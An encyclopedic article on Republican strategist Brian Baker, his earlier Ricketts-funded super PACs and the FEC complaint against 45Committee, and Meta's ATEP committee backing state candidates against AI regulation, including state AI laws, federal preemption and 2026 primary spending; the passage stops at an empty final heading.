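# Brian Baker and Meta's super PAC against state AI regulation

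## Brian Baker's career before Meta's super PAC, to 2025

Brian Baker is an American political strategist who has worked for Republican senators and donors. In September 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, chose him and the Democratic consulting firm Hilltop Public Solutions to run the American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP), a political committee that backs state candidates friendly to the AI industry. He had already run several similar committees, mostly with money from a few very rich families.

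### The legal forms

A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, and it must disclose its donors. It usually makes independent expenditures, meaning uncoordinated spending for or against a candidate. Most of this money goes to advertising.

Meta's state-level committees, which the press also calls super PACs, are 527 organizations, political groups registered under Section 527 of the US tax code. These groups pay no income tax on donations they raise and spend to influence who holds public office, at any level of government. A 527 organization that works only on state races does not register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign law. It reports its donors to the tax authorities or to state regulators.

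A nonprofit organized under Section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers "social welfare" groups, can also take unlimited donations and spend some of them on elections. It does not have to name its donors publicly, but elections may not be its main activity. It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit's name but not the names of the nonprofit's donors. A federal court described this gap in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission*, citing congressional researchers who had found that super PAC reports do not necessarily reveal the original source of the money.

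Federal law also forbids corporations to give to candidates for Congress or the presidency. According to Campaign Legal Center's 2018 *Complaint* against one of Baker's groups, a committee that gives to federal candidates may not take corporate money, but the FEC decided in 2010 that contribution limits do not apply to a committee that makes only independent expenditures. That decision relied on *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ruling of the same year that corporations have a constitutional right to spend independently on elections. The federal ban on gifts by ordinary corporations applies only to federal elections. States set the rules for their own races, and some forbid corporate gifts to candidates, but none may forbid independent spending. Meta therefore cannot give money to a candidate for the US Senate, but it can spend as much as it likes on independent advertising about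 a candidate for a state legislature.

### Ending Spending Action Fund

Early in his career, Baker advised two Republican senators, Bob Dole of Kansas and Richard Shelby of Alabama, according to a 2013 profile by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. By 2012 he was president of Ending Spending Action Fund, the super PAC of Joe Ricketts, who founded the brokerage TD Ameritrade and whose family owns the Chicago Cubs. Ricketts had put nearly $1.2 million into creating the fund in 2010, Fox Sports reported. Baker was also chairman and general counsel of Ricketts's nonprofit, Ending Spending, which began as a campaign against earmarks, the budget items legislators insert for projects in their own districts. Unlike the super PAC, the nonprofit did not have to name its donors.

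The fund first gained notice in the 2012 Republican primary for a US Senate seat in Nebraska, where it spent $255,000 on last-minute ads for Deb Fischer, who won, and against her opponents. That September, the fund announced a $12 million advertising campaign, with $10 million for Mitt Romney's run against President Barack Obama and the rest for congressional races. Ricketts gave the fund nearly $12.5 million before election day, by the Center for Public Integrity's count, and another $4.12 million in 2014, according to SourceWatch's wiki entry *Ending Spending*. Both groups called themselves nonpartisan, and Ricketts belonged to no party, but their money helped Republicans.

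The fund also had a state-level arm, Ending Spending Action Fund Wisconsin, which spent $245,000 on an ad supporting the state's Republican governor, Scott Walker, during the 2012 attempt to recall him. Wisconsin law did not require this type of committee to disclose donors, and the Center for Public Integrity could not establish who had paid. The ad was a small part of the $24.5 million that all such committees spent in the state, but it shows that Baker's organization was working in state politics, under state disclosure rules, long before Meta hired him.

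Baker became briefly prominent in May 2012 over an advertisement that never ran. The New York Times had obtained a $10 million proposal to tie Obama to his former pastor, the Reverend Jeremiah Wright, whose sermons had caused a scandal in the 2008 campaign. The proposal's title, as given in PBS's *Conservative Group Rejects Ad Proposal Tying Obama to Wright* (2012), began "The Defeat of Barack Hussein Obama" and called the scheme "the Ricketts Plan." In a statement for Ending Spending Action Fund (2012), Baker called the plan one of several submitted by outside vendors and wrote that it "reflects an approach to politics that Mr. Ricketts rejects." He added that Ricketts would keep to fiscal policy and avoid "attacks that seek to divide us socially or culturally." On MSNBC the next day, Baker said, "The world is full of bad ideas. This is one of them." The Christian Science Monitor's *Beware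 political neophytes* also quotes him as saying that the fund had neither requested the proposal nor paid for it.

### Future45 and 45Committee

Future45, a super PAC, and 45Committee, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, were paired in the same way for the 2016 presidential election. Both were founded in the spring of 2015 and named for the office of 45th president. Future45 originally aimed to oppose Hillary Clinton, according to FactCheck.org's profile *Future45/45Committee*. Its first donors included the hedge fund billionaires Kenneth Griffin and Paul Singer, who gave $250,000 each. It spent about $3.3 million through February 2016 and then went quiet. In September, Joe Ricketts's son Todd took over both groups and used them to support Donald Trump, though many of the donors he was calling had opposed Trump in the primaries. By the autumn, Baker was president of both groups.

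Nearly all the spending came late in the campaign. 45Committee reported $21,339,015 in independent expenditures between October 4 and November 5, 2016, all for Trump or against Clinton. Future45 spent almost as much in the same weeks and $26,945,036 over the whole election cycle, all against Clinton. These totals, from the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* (2019), come to about $48.3 million for the two groups. MapLight, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted only spending after Trump became the presumptive nominee and found almost $46 million, including $13 million spent in a single day.

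The donors to the super PAC, Future45, are on record. *Pro-Trump Super PAC Spends Millions on Anti-Socialism Ad, Hides Donors* (Kotch, 2018) lists $20 million from the casino magnate Sheldon Adelson and his wife, Miriam, four-fifths of Future45's revenue that year. Joe Ricketts, the wrestling executive Linda McMahon and the coal executive Joe Craft gave $1 million each. No such list exists for 45Committee, which took in $46.4 million in the twelve months to March 2017. MapLight traced $750,000 of 45Committee's 2015 money to the Wellspring Committee, another nonprofit that did not disclose its donors.

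When 45Committee's first Trump ads aired in October, Baker told The New York Times that the country needed "a builder and a proven job creator to get Americans working again," and that Clinton "is not the change our country needs." One of the ads, "Same Path," attacked Clinton, praised Trump as a job creator and closed on a ballot with his name lit up. 45Committee ran more than 5,200 broadcast spots, more than the Republican National Committee ran in the second half of the year, and concentrated them in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Florida.

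In the last week Future45 spent $10 million more on an ad about the FBI's renewed interest in Clinton's emails. The ad opened with footage of Richard Nixon saying that people must know whether their president is a crook. In *Donald Trump Is Getting a $10 Million TV Ad Boost From This Super PAC* (2016), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, Baker said that Clinton's "entire public career has spawned nothing but federal investigations" and that Trump would "bring real and needed change to Washington." He declined to name new donors. The purchase made the two groups the largest outside spenders on Trump's side.

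After the election, 45Committee promoted Trump's nominees for the Cabinet and the Supreme Court, and then the Republican tax bill. Future45 returned for the 2018 congressional elections with a $4.2 million national ad warning that Democrats would make the country socialist. Kotch explained that the super PAC filed quarterly and took in millions just after a filing deadline, so voters would probably not learn the donors' names until December. Baker, whom Kotch identified as an adviser to Joe Ricketts, told The New York Times that the group was "trying to help level the playing field" against better-funded Democrats.

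### The complaint against 45Committee

In August 2018 Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan group that litigates over campaign finance, filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that 45Committee was a political committee and had broken federal law by failing to register as one and report its donors. The case became Matter Under Review (MUR) 7486. The complaint was against the organization, not Baker, who appears in the file as its president and as the source of the October 2016 remarks about Clinton.

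Federal law treats a group as a political committee if it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a calendar year to influence federal elections and its "major purpose" is electing or defeating federal candidates. The Supreme Court added the major-purpose condition in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to protect groups that only discuss issues. 45Committee did not dispute that it had passed $1,000. Its major purpose was harder to settle because the share of its money that went to elections depended on the period chosen. The FEC's lawyers set out the figures below, which count both independent expenditures and "electioneering communications" as election spending. Electioneering communications are ads that name a candidate shortly before an election, whether or not they ask for a vote.

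| Period | Election spending | All spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2016 | $22.0 million | $42.6 million | 51.7% |
| Fiscal year, April 2016 to March 2017 | $22.3 million | $45.6 million | 49.0% |
| Lifetime, from April 2015 | $23.9 million | $59.9 million | 39.9% |

45Committee argued in its defense that it was an issue-advocacy and lobbying organization, and that election spending had stayed below half of its total spending in every fiscal year and over its lifetime. It cited its policy advertising and its campaigns to confirm officials such as Attorney General Jeff Sessions and Justice Neil Gorsuch.

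The FEC's lawyers disagreed. In August 2019 they recommended that the commission find "reason to believe" a violation had occurred and open an investigation, with power to compel evidence. They pointed out that no court had ever required a group to spend most of its money on elections to count as a political committee. They also gave weight to press reports that Todd Ricketts had been pitching 45Committee to donors as a way to help Trump without being seen to do so.

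An investigation needs the votes of four of the six commissioners, and no more than three commissioners may come from one party. The first vote, in June 2020, split 2–2 along party lines. The second, in December 2021, went 3–2 in favor with one abstention, one vote short. The commission closed the file on August 29, 2022, one of its lawyers told 45Committee's attorneys (Shonkwiler, 2022).

Republican commissioners Cooksey and Trainor then argued in their *Statement of Reasons* that a single election year gives a skewed picture of any group, that the lifetime share was under 40 percent, and that the press reports relied on anonymous sources. They added that the five-year limit for penalties had passed or was about to pass by the time of the later votes. Broussard and Weintraub replied in their own *Statement of Reasons* that the law defines a political committee by the calendar year, not by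 the group's lifetime. They also thought their colleagues had applied too strict a standard to a vote that only opens an inquiry.

The percentages alone cannot establish the group's purpose. Shifting the twelve-month window by three months moves the political share of spending across the 50 percent mark, and counting all of the group's stated operating costs as political makes the fiscal-year figure 49.98 percent. Evidence of what donors were told would have revealed more about purpose, but the investigation meant to collect it never took place.

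Campaign Legal Center also went to court and won a ruling that the FEC had unlawfully failed to act. In April 2022 it sued 45Committee directly, under a provision that lets complainants sue when the commission ignores such a ruling. It then emerged that the commission had held its December 2021 vote within the thirty days the court had allowed. In *Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee, Inc* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that even a failed vote counted as acting, which ended the suit. Neither the commission nor a court ever decided whether 45Committee had broken the law.

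### Work for Mark Zuckerberg

Baker's connection with Meta began with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2020 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave $400 million to a nonprofit that helped local officials run elections safely during the pandemic. They regarded the gift as nonpartisan, but many Republicans, including Trump, called the money "Zuckerbucks" and saw it as an attempt to raise turnout in Democratic areas. A complaint about the grants also reached the FEC, with Zuckerberg and Chan among the respondents. In FEC's *MUR #7854*, the commissioners voted 6–0 to find no reason to believe that one of the nonprofits involved, the Center for Election Innovation and Research, had made prohibited corporate contributions.

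Theodore Schleifer and Mike Isaac reported in The New York Times in September 2024, in an article that the NZ Herald republished, that Zuckerberg had hired Baker after the criticism to improve his own standing with right-wing media and Republican officials. They did not say when he was hired. They described Baker only as "a prominent Republican strategist" and did not mention the Ricketts groups, so only his name and line of work link him to the former president of Future45.

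Before the November 2024 election, according to the same article, Baker stressed to Trump and his top aides that Zuckerberg had no plans to make similar donations. The article attributes this to one unnamed person familiar with the discussions, and Zuckerberg's representatives declined to comment. The message matches Zuckerberg's public position at the time. In August he had written to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that he would not repeat the 2020 contributions because they had made him appear not to be neutral. Pringle (2024), in *Zuckerberg blasts Biden administration for pressuring Meta to censor COVID content*, read the letter as Zuckerberg distancing himself from that year's presidential election.

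Zuckerberg also spoke with Trump by telephone twice that summer. In January 2025 he cohosted a reception for Trump's inauguration. Fortune (2025) named Miriam Adelson and Todd Ricketts, whose families had financed Future45, among the other hosts. It is unknown how much Baker contributed to the improved relations between Zuckerberg and Trump. His reported assurance covered Zuckerberg's own gifts for running elections, not political spending by Meta. Meta put Baker in charge of ATEP in September 2025.

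## The launch in 2025, its stated aims and the state laws at issue

Meta announced ATEP on September 23, 2025, telling Axios first. According to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, the committee under Baker and Hilltop would support state candidates from both parties. Rachel Holland, a Meta spokesperson, said the company's investment was in the "tens of millions" of dollars. She said Meta could not yet say which states would come first and had not decided how many people the committee would employ.

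Holland gave the committee three aims: to promote and defend American technology companies and US leadership in technology, to argue for progress in AI, and to put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI.

Axios attributed the focus on state elections to state legislatures often passing bills far more easily than Congress, which passes little. Technology lobbyists had fought off most unwelcome bills in Congress. A month earlier Meta had launched META California for that state's elections, and the backers of Leading the Future, a separate network, had announced $100 million of their own.

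On its disclosure page, Meta describes a broader purpose than the three aims. It says it uses four 527 organizations, including ATEP, to support state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities." Those priorities include data privacy, young users, competition, AI, economic growth and Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. ATEP could therefore support a candidate for reasons that have little to do with AI.

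The tax filings give much less detail. According to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, Baker's Republican committee registered its purpose as "Support or oppose the election of state and local candidates." That statement does not mention AI, technology or parents, and it commits the group to no policy.

### Baker's own words

Two Meta employees, Holland and vice president of public policy Brian Rice, made most of the public case for ATEP. Rice warned of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" that threatened American innovation and investment, and said Meta would help elect state candidates who embraced AI development.

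In a statement quoted by Quartz, Baker said, "We need state legislators who will champion our tech future ..." He added, "We'll fight to keep the US ahead of the curve."

Neither sentence mentions AI by name, or any bill or law. "Patchwork" is Rice's word, and the figure of 1,100 state bills, which was often repeated in later arguments, came from Holland. Baker presented the election of state legislators as a contest with foreign rivals, which fits Holland's remark that poorly written state rules could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. He was speaking for a Meta-funded committee, so his statement is better evidence of the campaign's message than of his own views on the technology. No public statement by Baker on the risks of AI can be found.

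### The patchwork argument

Together, Rice and Holland argue that states are producing a very large number of technology bills, that the differences among their rules burden developers, and that this burden helps China.

Holland's figure of 1,100 bills is close to the count in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients. State legislators had introduced 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 by November 21, and 136 had become law. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly, including bills on study committees, money for AI education, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Of the 136 new laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), 19 applied only to public bodies, and 26 imposed no duties. Only 26 placed specific duties on private companies that develop AI or use it in their business, about one for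 every 44 bills introduced. MultiState's final figures for the year, in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, were slightly higher, at 1,208 bills and 144 laws.

Counts that use narrower definitions are much lower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted 210 bills in 2025 that would affect private companies, about 20 of which passed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills behind the "1,000+" figure in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*. He found that roughly 40 percent did not really concern AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest set no specific requirements for AI developers. He estimated that at most about 40 bills proposed each year matter for frontier AI, the most capable systems, and most of those fail. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, also put the number of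 substantive regulatory bills at a few dozen, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

The industry still has some grounds for concern. Companies have to track bills that may never pass, and the number of AI laws enacted rose from 99 in 2024 to 144 in 2025. By March 2026, legislators in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced more than 800 further bills, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). The foundation, which is skeptical of state rules, objected that legislators had hardly had time to study the costs and benefits. But the number of bills reflects legislators' interest and is a poor guide to what companies must do.

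The second premise, that differing rules are costly, has better support, though neither Rice nor Holland gave a figure for the cost in their launch statements. Chatbots are the clearest case. Illinois requires anyone offering therapy, including through an AI service, to be a licensed professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they tell users they are not human and follow limits on advertising and selling personal data. A therapy app legal in Utah could therefore be illegal in Illinois. States introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the result as an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape."

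Different rules don't necessarily contradict one another, however. A company can often meet all of them by following the strictest, at some cost. Adler asked critics of state regulation to point to actual contradictions instead of citing a total to imply them. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, specifically regulated developers or deployers (businesses and others that use AI systems). Hayden concluded that the states shared similar concerns, such as transparency, safety and accountability, and that their laws could serve as a model for a federal standard. This counters the claim that state laws are chaotic more than the claim that they are costly, since two states can share a concern and still require different paperwork. Hayden also accepted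 that a carefully limited federal standard could be useful.

State politicians answer, more practically, that Congress has left the work to them. A Texas Republican quoted in the Texas Tribune said that "it's hard for Congress to do stuff" and that states should not be "locked down" in the meantime (Cobler, 2025). Views on state rules also do not divide neatly by party. The Consumer Federation of America found that 136 of 219 AI bills signed into law, or 62 percent, came from states that Trump won in 2024.

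The premise about China supports the case against state laws only if those laws slow the development of American AI. Most of the laws in the count could hardly do that. A ban on sexual deepfakes, or a rule that an insurer may not let software alone deny a claim, does not make it harder to train a leading model. Some of the laws help the industry. Hayden found 43 budget laws in 28 states with money for AI-related research, training and other projects. The argument is stronger against rules that apply directly to the largest developers and against limits on the data centers they need, but the launch statements contained no example of a state law that had delayed a model or moved work abroad.

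### Frontier models and high-risk decisions

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 six days after Meta announced ATEP. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to large developers of frontier models. Each developer must write, follow and publish a safety framework explaining how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practices. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill also sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener.

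New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision when ATEP began work, and she signed it in December 2025. It requires frontier developers to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed went further than SB 53 by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which Hayden summarizes as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The compliance website AI Law Tracker gives the act's effective date as January 1, 2027.

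Colorado's AI Act concerns decisions about people in areas such as employment, insurance and housing. As passed in 2024, it required developers and deployers to take care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unlawful bias in automated decisions. Deployers had to assess the effects of their systems, and developers had to publish information about the risks. The International Association of Privacy Professionals calls the act the first major commercial AI law to apply across industries.

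Colorado's experience gives some support to both sides. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations, later asked legislators to rework it, and said he would prefer a federal framework. Attempts at a compromise failed in 2025, and the legislature postponed the law's effective date to June 30, 2026. AI Law Tracker now lists the date as January 1, 2027. So even Colorado found the law hard to put into practice. But other states did not rush to copy it, as companies had feared they would. According to *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, no state enacted a similarly broad discrimination law in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest.

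### Chatbots, children and data centers

Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law regulates companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional company. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and must take measures against sexual content. Customer service bots, video game characters and simple voice assistants are exempt.

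AB 1064 would have been stricter. It would have barred minors from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. Newsom vetoed it when he signed SB 243, saying AB 1064 could amount to a ban on children's use of such products. The legislature returned to chatbots in 2026, and by mid-September Newsom had signed several new bills on chatbots and on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

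Limits on data centers restrict the buildings, not the software. Opponents of new data centers usually object to their demand for water and electricity, and some want a temporary halt to construction. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, southwest of Fort Worth, considered such a moratorium in early 2026 but voted it down after a state senator warned them that Texas counties had no authority to impose one. The dispute was as much about who may decide as about data centers, and the Texas legislature can take up that question when it next meets, in January 2027.

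Meta advocates for policies that "make it possible to build and maintain the physical infrastructure" behind its services, which includes data centers. Its committees backed candidates particularly in states weighing data center moratoriums or AI legislation, according to Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Nothing links ATEP to the Hood County commissioners' vote.

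The launch statements and Meta's policy page state no position on SB 53, the RAISE Act, Colorado's act, SB 243 or AB 1064. On the page, Meta asks for "pro-innovation regulation" and "smart regulation" of AI, terms that supporters of any of these laws could also use. Meta belongs to many trade groups that lobby on state bills, but it says membership does not mean it endorses their positions, so a trade group's opposition to a bill does not prove that Meta opposes it.

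### Age checks by app stores

Meta openly wants one kind of regulation. It complains that lawmakers are passing a "patchwork of different laws" about teenagers online, and calls for legislation requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. This would let parents supervise their children's apps in one place. The proposal is the most concrete one behind ATEP's third aim. Utah and Texas both passed laws of this kind in 2025, months before the committee's launch.

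The proposal also has a commercial advantage for Meta, because Apple and Google run the main app stores in the United States and would have to do most of the checking. A single check at the store may well be easier for parents than a separate one in every app, and it could spare families from giving proof of age to dozens of companies.

App-store approval would not replace a law like SB 243, however. A parent who approves Instagram lets a child use the app but has no say over how a chatbot inside it responds to a child who mentions suicide. SB 243 makes the chatbot's operator responsible for that response. The difference mattered to Meta's critics in the weeks before the launch. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that campaigns against limits on state AI laws, pointed to a Reuters report that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are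 romantic or sensual." App-store approval would not have changed those guidelines. A state could adopt both approaches, but they assign duties to different companies.

### Federal preemption

Electing friendly legislators changes policy one state at a time, while federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, could remove many of the disputed rules at once. Congress has the power to pass such a law because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the debate is mostly about how much to override and what to put in its place.

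In the summer of 2025, before Meta launched ATEP, Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in their budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt failed later that year. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. In March 2026, the White House followed the order with a framework for Congress to enact, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

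David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the plan with an argument much like Rice's. He described "fifty states going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills introduced in 2026. Hayden objected that technology lobbyists had sought such broad preemption that earlier versions would probably have overridden existing state rules on social media too. He preferred the approach of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, whose bill would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Under such a law, much of the variation among chatbot rules would remain.

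By June 2026, six months after Trump's warning, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Trump had pushed for a federal framework and preemption of "cumbersome" state laws, Jenkins (2026) reported in August in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. In September, Zuckerberg and other technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to police themselves. Anastasakos describes the accord as voluntary, so it leaves state law unchanged.

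As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. On December 1, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group to which Meta belongs, published its annual survey of AI legislation. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) says the survey found interest in AI legislation from both parties.

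## Money and candidates in the 2026 primaries

While preemption stalled in Congress, Meta's committees started spending on the 2026 state primaries. The company had committed $65 million, by far its largest investment in elections, but very little of it had gone into campaigns for candidates by the middle of the year.

### How the $65 million was divided

Meta gave META California $20 million in the summer of 2025 and ATEP $45 million in September. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* lists the two committees as the recipients of the whole sum.

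ATEP was then to pay for two smaller committees, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. Both reported having no money in their first tax filings, which covered the last weeks of 2025. Each took in $2.75 million between January and March 2026, according to the filings in ProPublica's database and its entry *Making Our Tomorrow*. ProPublica's list of large California donors shows that ATEP gave about $6 million to other political groups, which is consistent with the two committees' combined $5.5 million, rounded up.

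If all of the $5.5 million came from ATEP, then ATEP had $39.5 million left, and the four committees together had 20 + 39.5 + 2.75 + 2.75 = $65 million. Some accounts count the $45 million twice. Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026), for instance, describes Forge the Future as the super PAC "backed by a $45 million investment" from Meta. Adding that figure to ATEP's $45 million and the California committee's $20 million would give $110 million.

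Waltens, an editor at the conservative news site Texas Scorecard, found that Forge the Future's Texas filing named Meta itself, not ATEP, as the donor of $1.365 million in February. If Meta gave that money directly, the true total is slightly above $65 million. ProPublica's list does credit Meta with about $46 million, but that figure is rounded and may include gifts to unrelated groups.

### Texas

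Forge the Future Project, which Baker led, launched its first Texas ads on February 20, eleven days before the March 3 primary. It spent more than $1.2 million on twelve Republicans. Nearly all of the money went through FP1 Strategies, a consulting firm in Virginia, and paid for digital ads, mail and phone calls. The filings don't identify who picked the candidates, so Baker's influence on the choice can only be inferred from his position.

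| Candidate | Office | Spending by Forge the Future | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | $495,000 | Lost with 23.7% |
| Trent Ashby | State Senate, District 3 | $194,000 | Won with 62.3% |
| David Cook | State Senate, District 22 | $174,000 | Won with 67.4% |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate, District 4 | $152,000 | Won with 77.2% |
| Eight incumbents | State House | About $215,000 in all | All won |

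The spending figures come from Waltens, and the vote shares come from Branch Politics' *Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, Republican Primary* and its pages on Senate Districts 3, 22 and 4. The eight House members were Cole Hefner, Cody Harris, Morgan Meyer, Helen Kerwin, Pat Curry, Caroline Harris Davila, Lacey Hull and Janie Lopez. Forge the Future spent nearly $38,000 each on Hefner and Cody Harris and just under $9,000 on Lopez. Only two Republican House incumbents in the state lost that day, according to *2026 Texas primary election results* (Cave, 2026), and neither was on Meta's list.

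Eleven of the twelve candidates won their nominations, but the one who lost, Hancock, had received about 40 percent of the money. He was the acting comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, and Governor Greg Abbott's choice for the job. Don Huffines, a former state senator, beat him with 57.4 percent of the vote. Cobler reported that polls had shown Huffines ahead for weeks and that Abbott spent millions on Hancock in the last days without effect. Meta's contribution was small by comparison. It is not clear what Meta wanted from this office. The comptroller does not write AI rules, but does certify the data centers that qualify for a Texas sales tax exemption.

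Most of the winners didn't need the super PAC's help. Cave notes that Abbott and President Trump endorsed every Republican House incumbent in the primary, and Cook had both of their endorsements and the lieutenant governor's. Ashby's race was a better test of the super PAC's influence, because the lieutenant governor stayed out of it and observers considered Ashby's opponent, Rhonda Ward, a serious challenger. But Ashby won by almost 25 points, a margin that eleven days of advertising are unlikely to explain.

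None of the twelve went to a runoff. The May 26 runoffs affected Meta's list only by deciding who would oppose Janie Lopez in November. *2026 Texas primary runoff results* (Cave, 2026) reported that her opponent would be Oziel Ochoa Jr., an educator, and that Democrats were expected to target the district. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Ligon won a second contest on May 2, a special election for the same Senate seat, which its previous holder had left early. He would serve until January 2027 and face the same Democrat, Ron Angeletti, again in November for a full term.

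The Texas and Illinois races were all state races, though some later accounts describe them as congressional. The mistake is easy to make because other AI groups were spending on Texas candidates for Congress in the same weeks. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $5.06 million in AI-linked spending on Texas congressional races, none of it for candidates Forge the Future backed. The tracker also labels a US House seat "TX House District 10", which a reader could easily take for a seat in the Texas House.

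### Illinois and the states that followed

Making Our Tomorrow backed four Democrats for the Illinois House in the March 17 primary, and three lost. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* put the committee's spending at about $750,000 and called the outcome "a dismal showing." The committee's tax filing shows slightly less, $694,332 for the whole quarter, perhaps because some bills were still unpaid at the end of March.

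Paul Kendrick won the nomination for a seat in Chicago, while Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and sitting representative Jaime Andrade lost. Andrade lost the 40th District to Miguel Alvelo Rivera. United Working Families' *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026) congratulated Alvelo Rivera as a first-time nominee, so he had no votes on AI bills that Meta could have objected to. IPM Newsroom does not report any of the candidates' positions on AI, so it is difficult to tell why Meta's committee chose these four races.

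The losses don't necessarily show that voters objected to AI money. A committee funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel spent more than $2.5 million on ten legislative races in the Chicago area, and its candidates won seven. The three who lost, Andrade, Kearney and Braun, also had the AI industry's support, but voters elsewhere in the area nominated candidates with plenty of corporate support.

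The spending in Illinois also came late. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker that promotes a pledge against AI money, logged five rounds of mailers, digital ads and voter contact by Making Our Tomorrow between March 5 and March 16, totaling about $286,000. On the same ballot, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won. Both were congressional races, and Meta's committees had no part in them. Baker's connection to Illinois is indirect, through ATEP.

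Through June 22, the tracker recorded spending by Meta's groups in only these two states. Anastasakos later described support for both parties in the primaries but named no state except California. In May, Leading the Future, which is not one of Meta's groups, endorsed sixteen Republican state legislators in eight states, including Georgia, Florida and Arizona.

### California

META California is a separate operation with its own leadership. Meta's Brian Rice heads it, according to TechBriefly (2025). No report on the committee describes Baker as involved in it.

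Meta justified the committee by arguing that California's rules could drive AI work away. "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation," a spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. TechBriefly reported that Meta had lobbied earlier in 2025 against SB 53, the frontier-model bill. ATEP's launch statements did not mention that position.

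Meta had much more at stake in California than in Illinois. Legislators were considering more than 50 bills to regulate AI in the session that began in December 2024, according to a CalMatters article republished by Route Fifty (2026). Democrats hold a supermajority, so a committee that wants to influence those bills has to work largely with Democrats.

Its largest known investment was the roughly $1.2 million that META California spent on Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former US health secretary who was running for governor. Most of that probably came in one payment before the June primary. The campaign of Tom Steyer, a billionaire and rival Democrat, put that payment at $950,000. In Steyer for Governor's release *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs*, Steyer's spokesperson called Becerra Meta's "best bet to protect their profits." The release also accused Becerra of giving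 "a rambling non-answer" about data centers and AI in a debate. If this opponent's description is fair, Meta was backing a candidate without a clear program on AI, perhaps because it preferred him to Steyer.

Becerra was an exception in advancing to the November election. Most candidates favored by Silicon Valley lost in June, according to KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results*, though some tech-backed super PACs did better. In a Bloomberg column, *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged*, Smith (2026) called Big Tech the clear loser of the night. Both assessments cover the whole industry, including executives who gave their own money.

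In August 2025, Meta also gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 incumbent legislators of both parties, according to CalMatters (2026). The $65 million does not include another $5 million that Meta gave to California Leads, a separate committee.

By the autumn, technology companies and their allies had supplied at least 20 percent of all contributions to outside groups active in California's legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026). They had also fully or partly funded five of the ten groups that spent the most. The 20 percent combines money from Google, Meta and others, so it isn't a measure of META California's own spending on legislators.

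### Money committed and money spent

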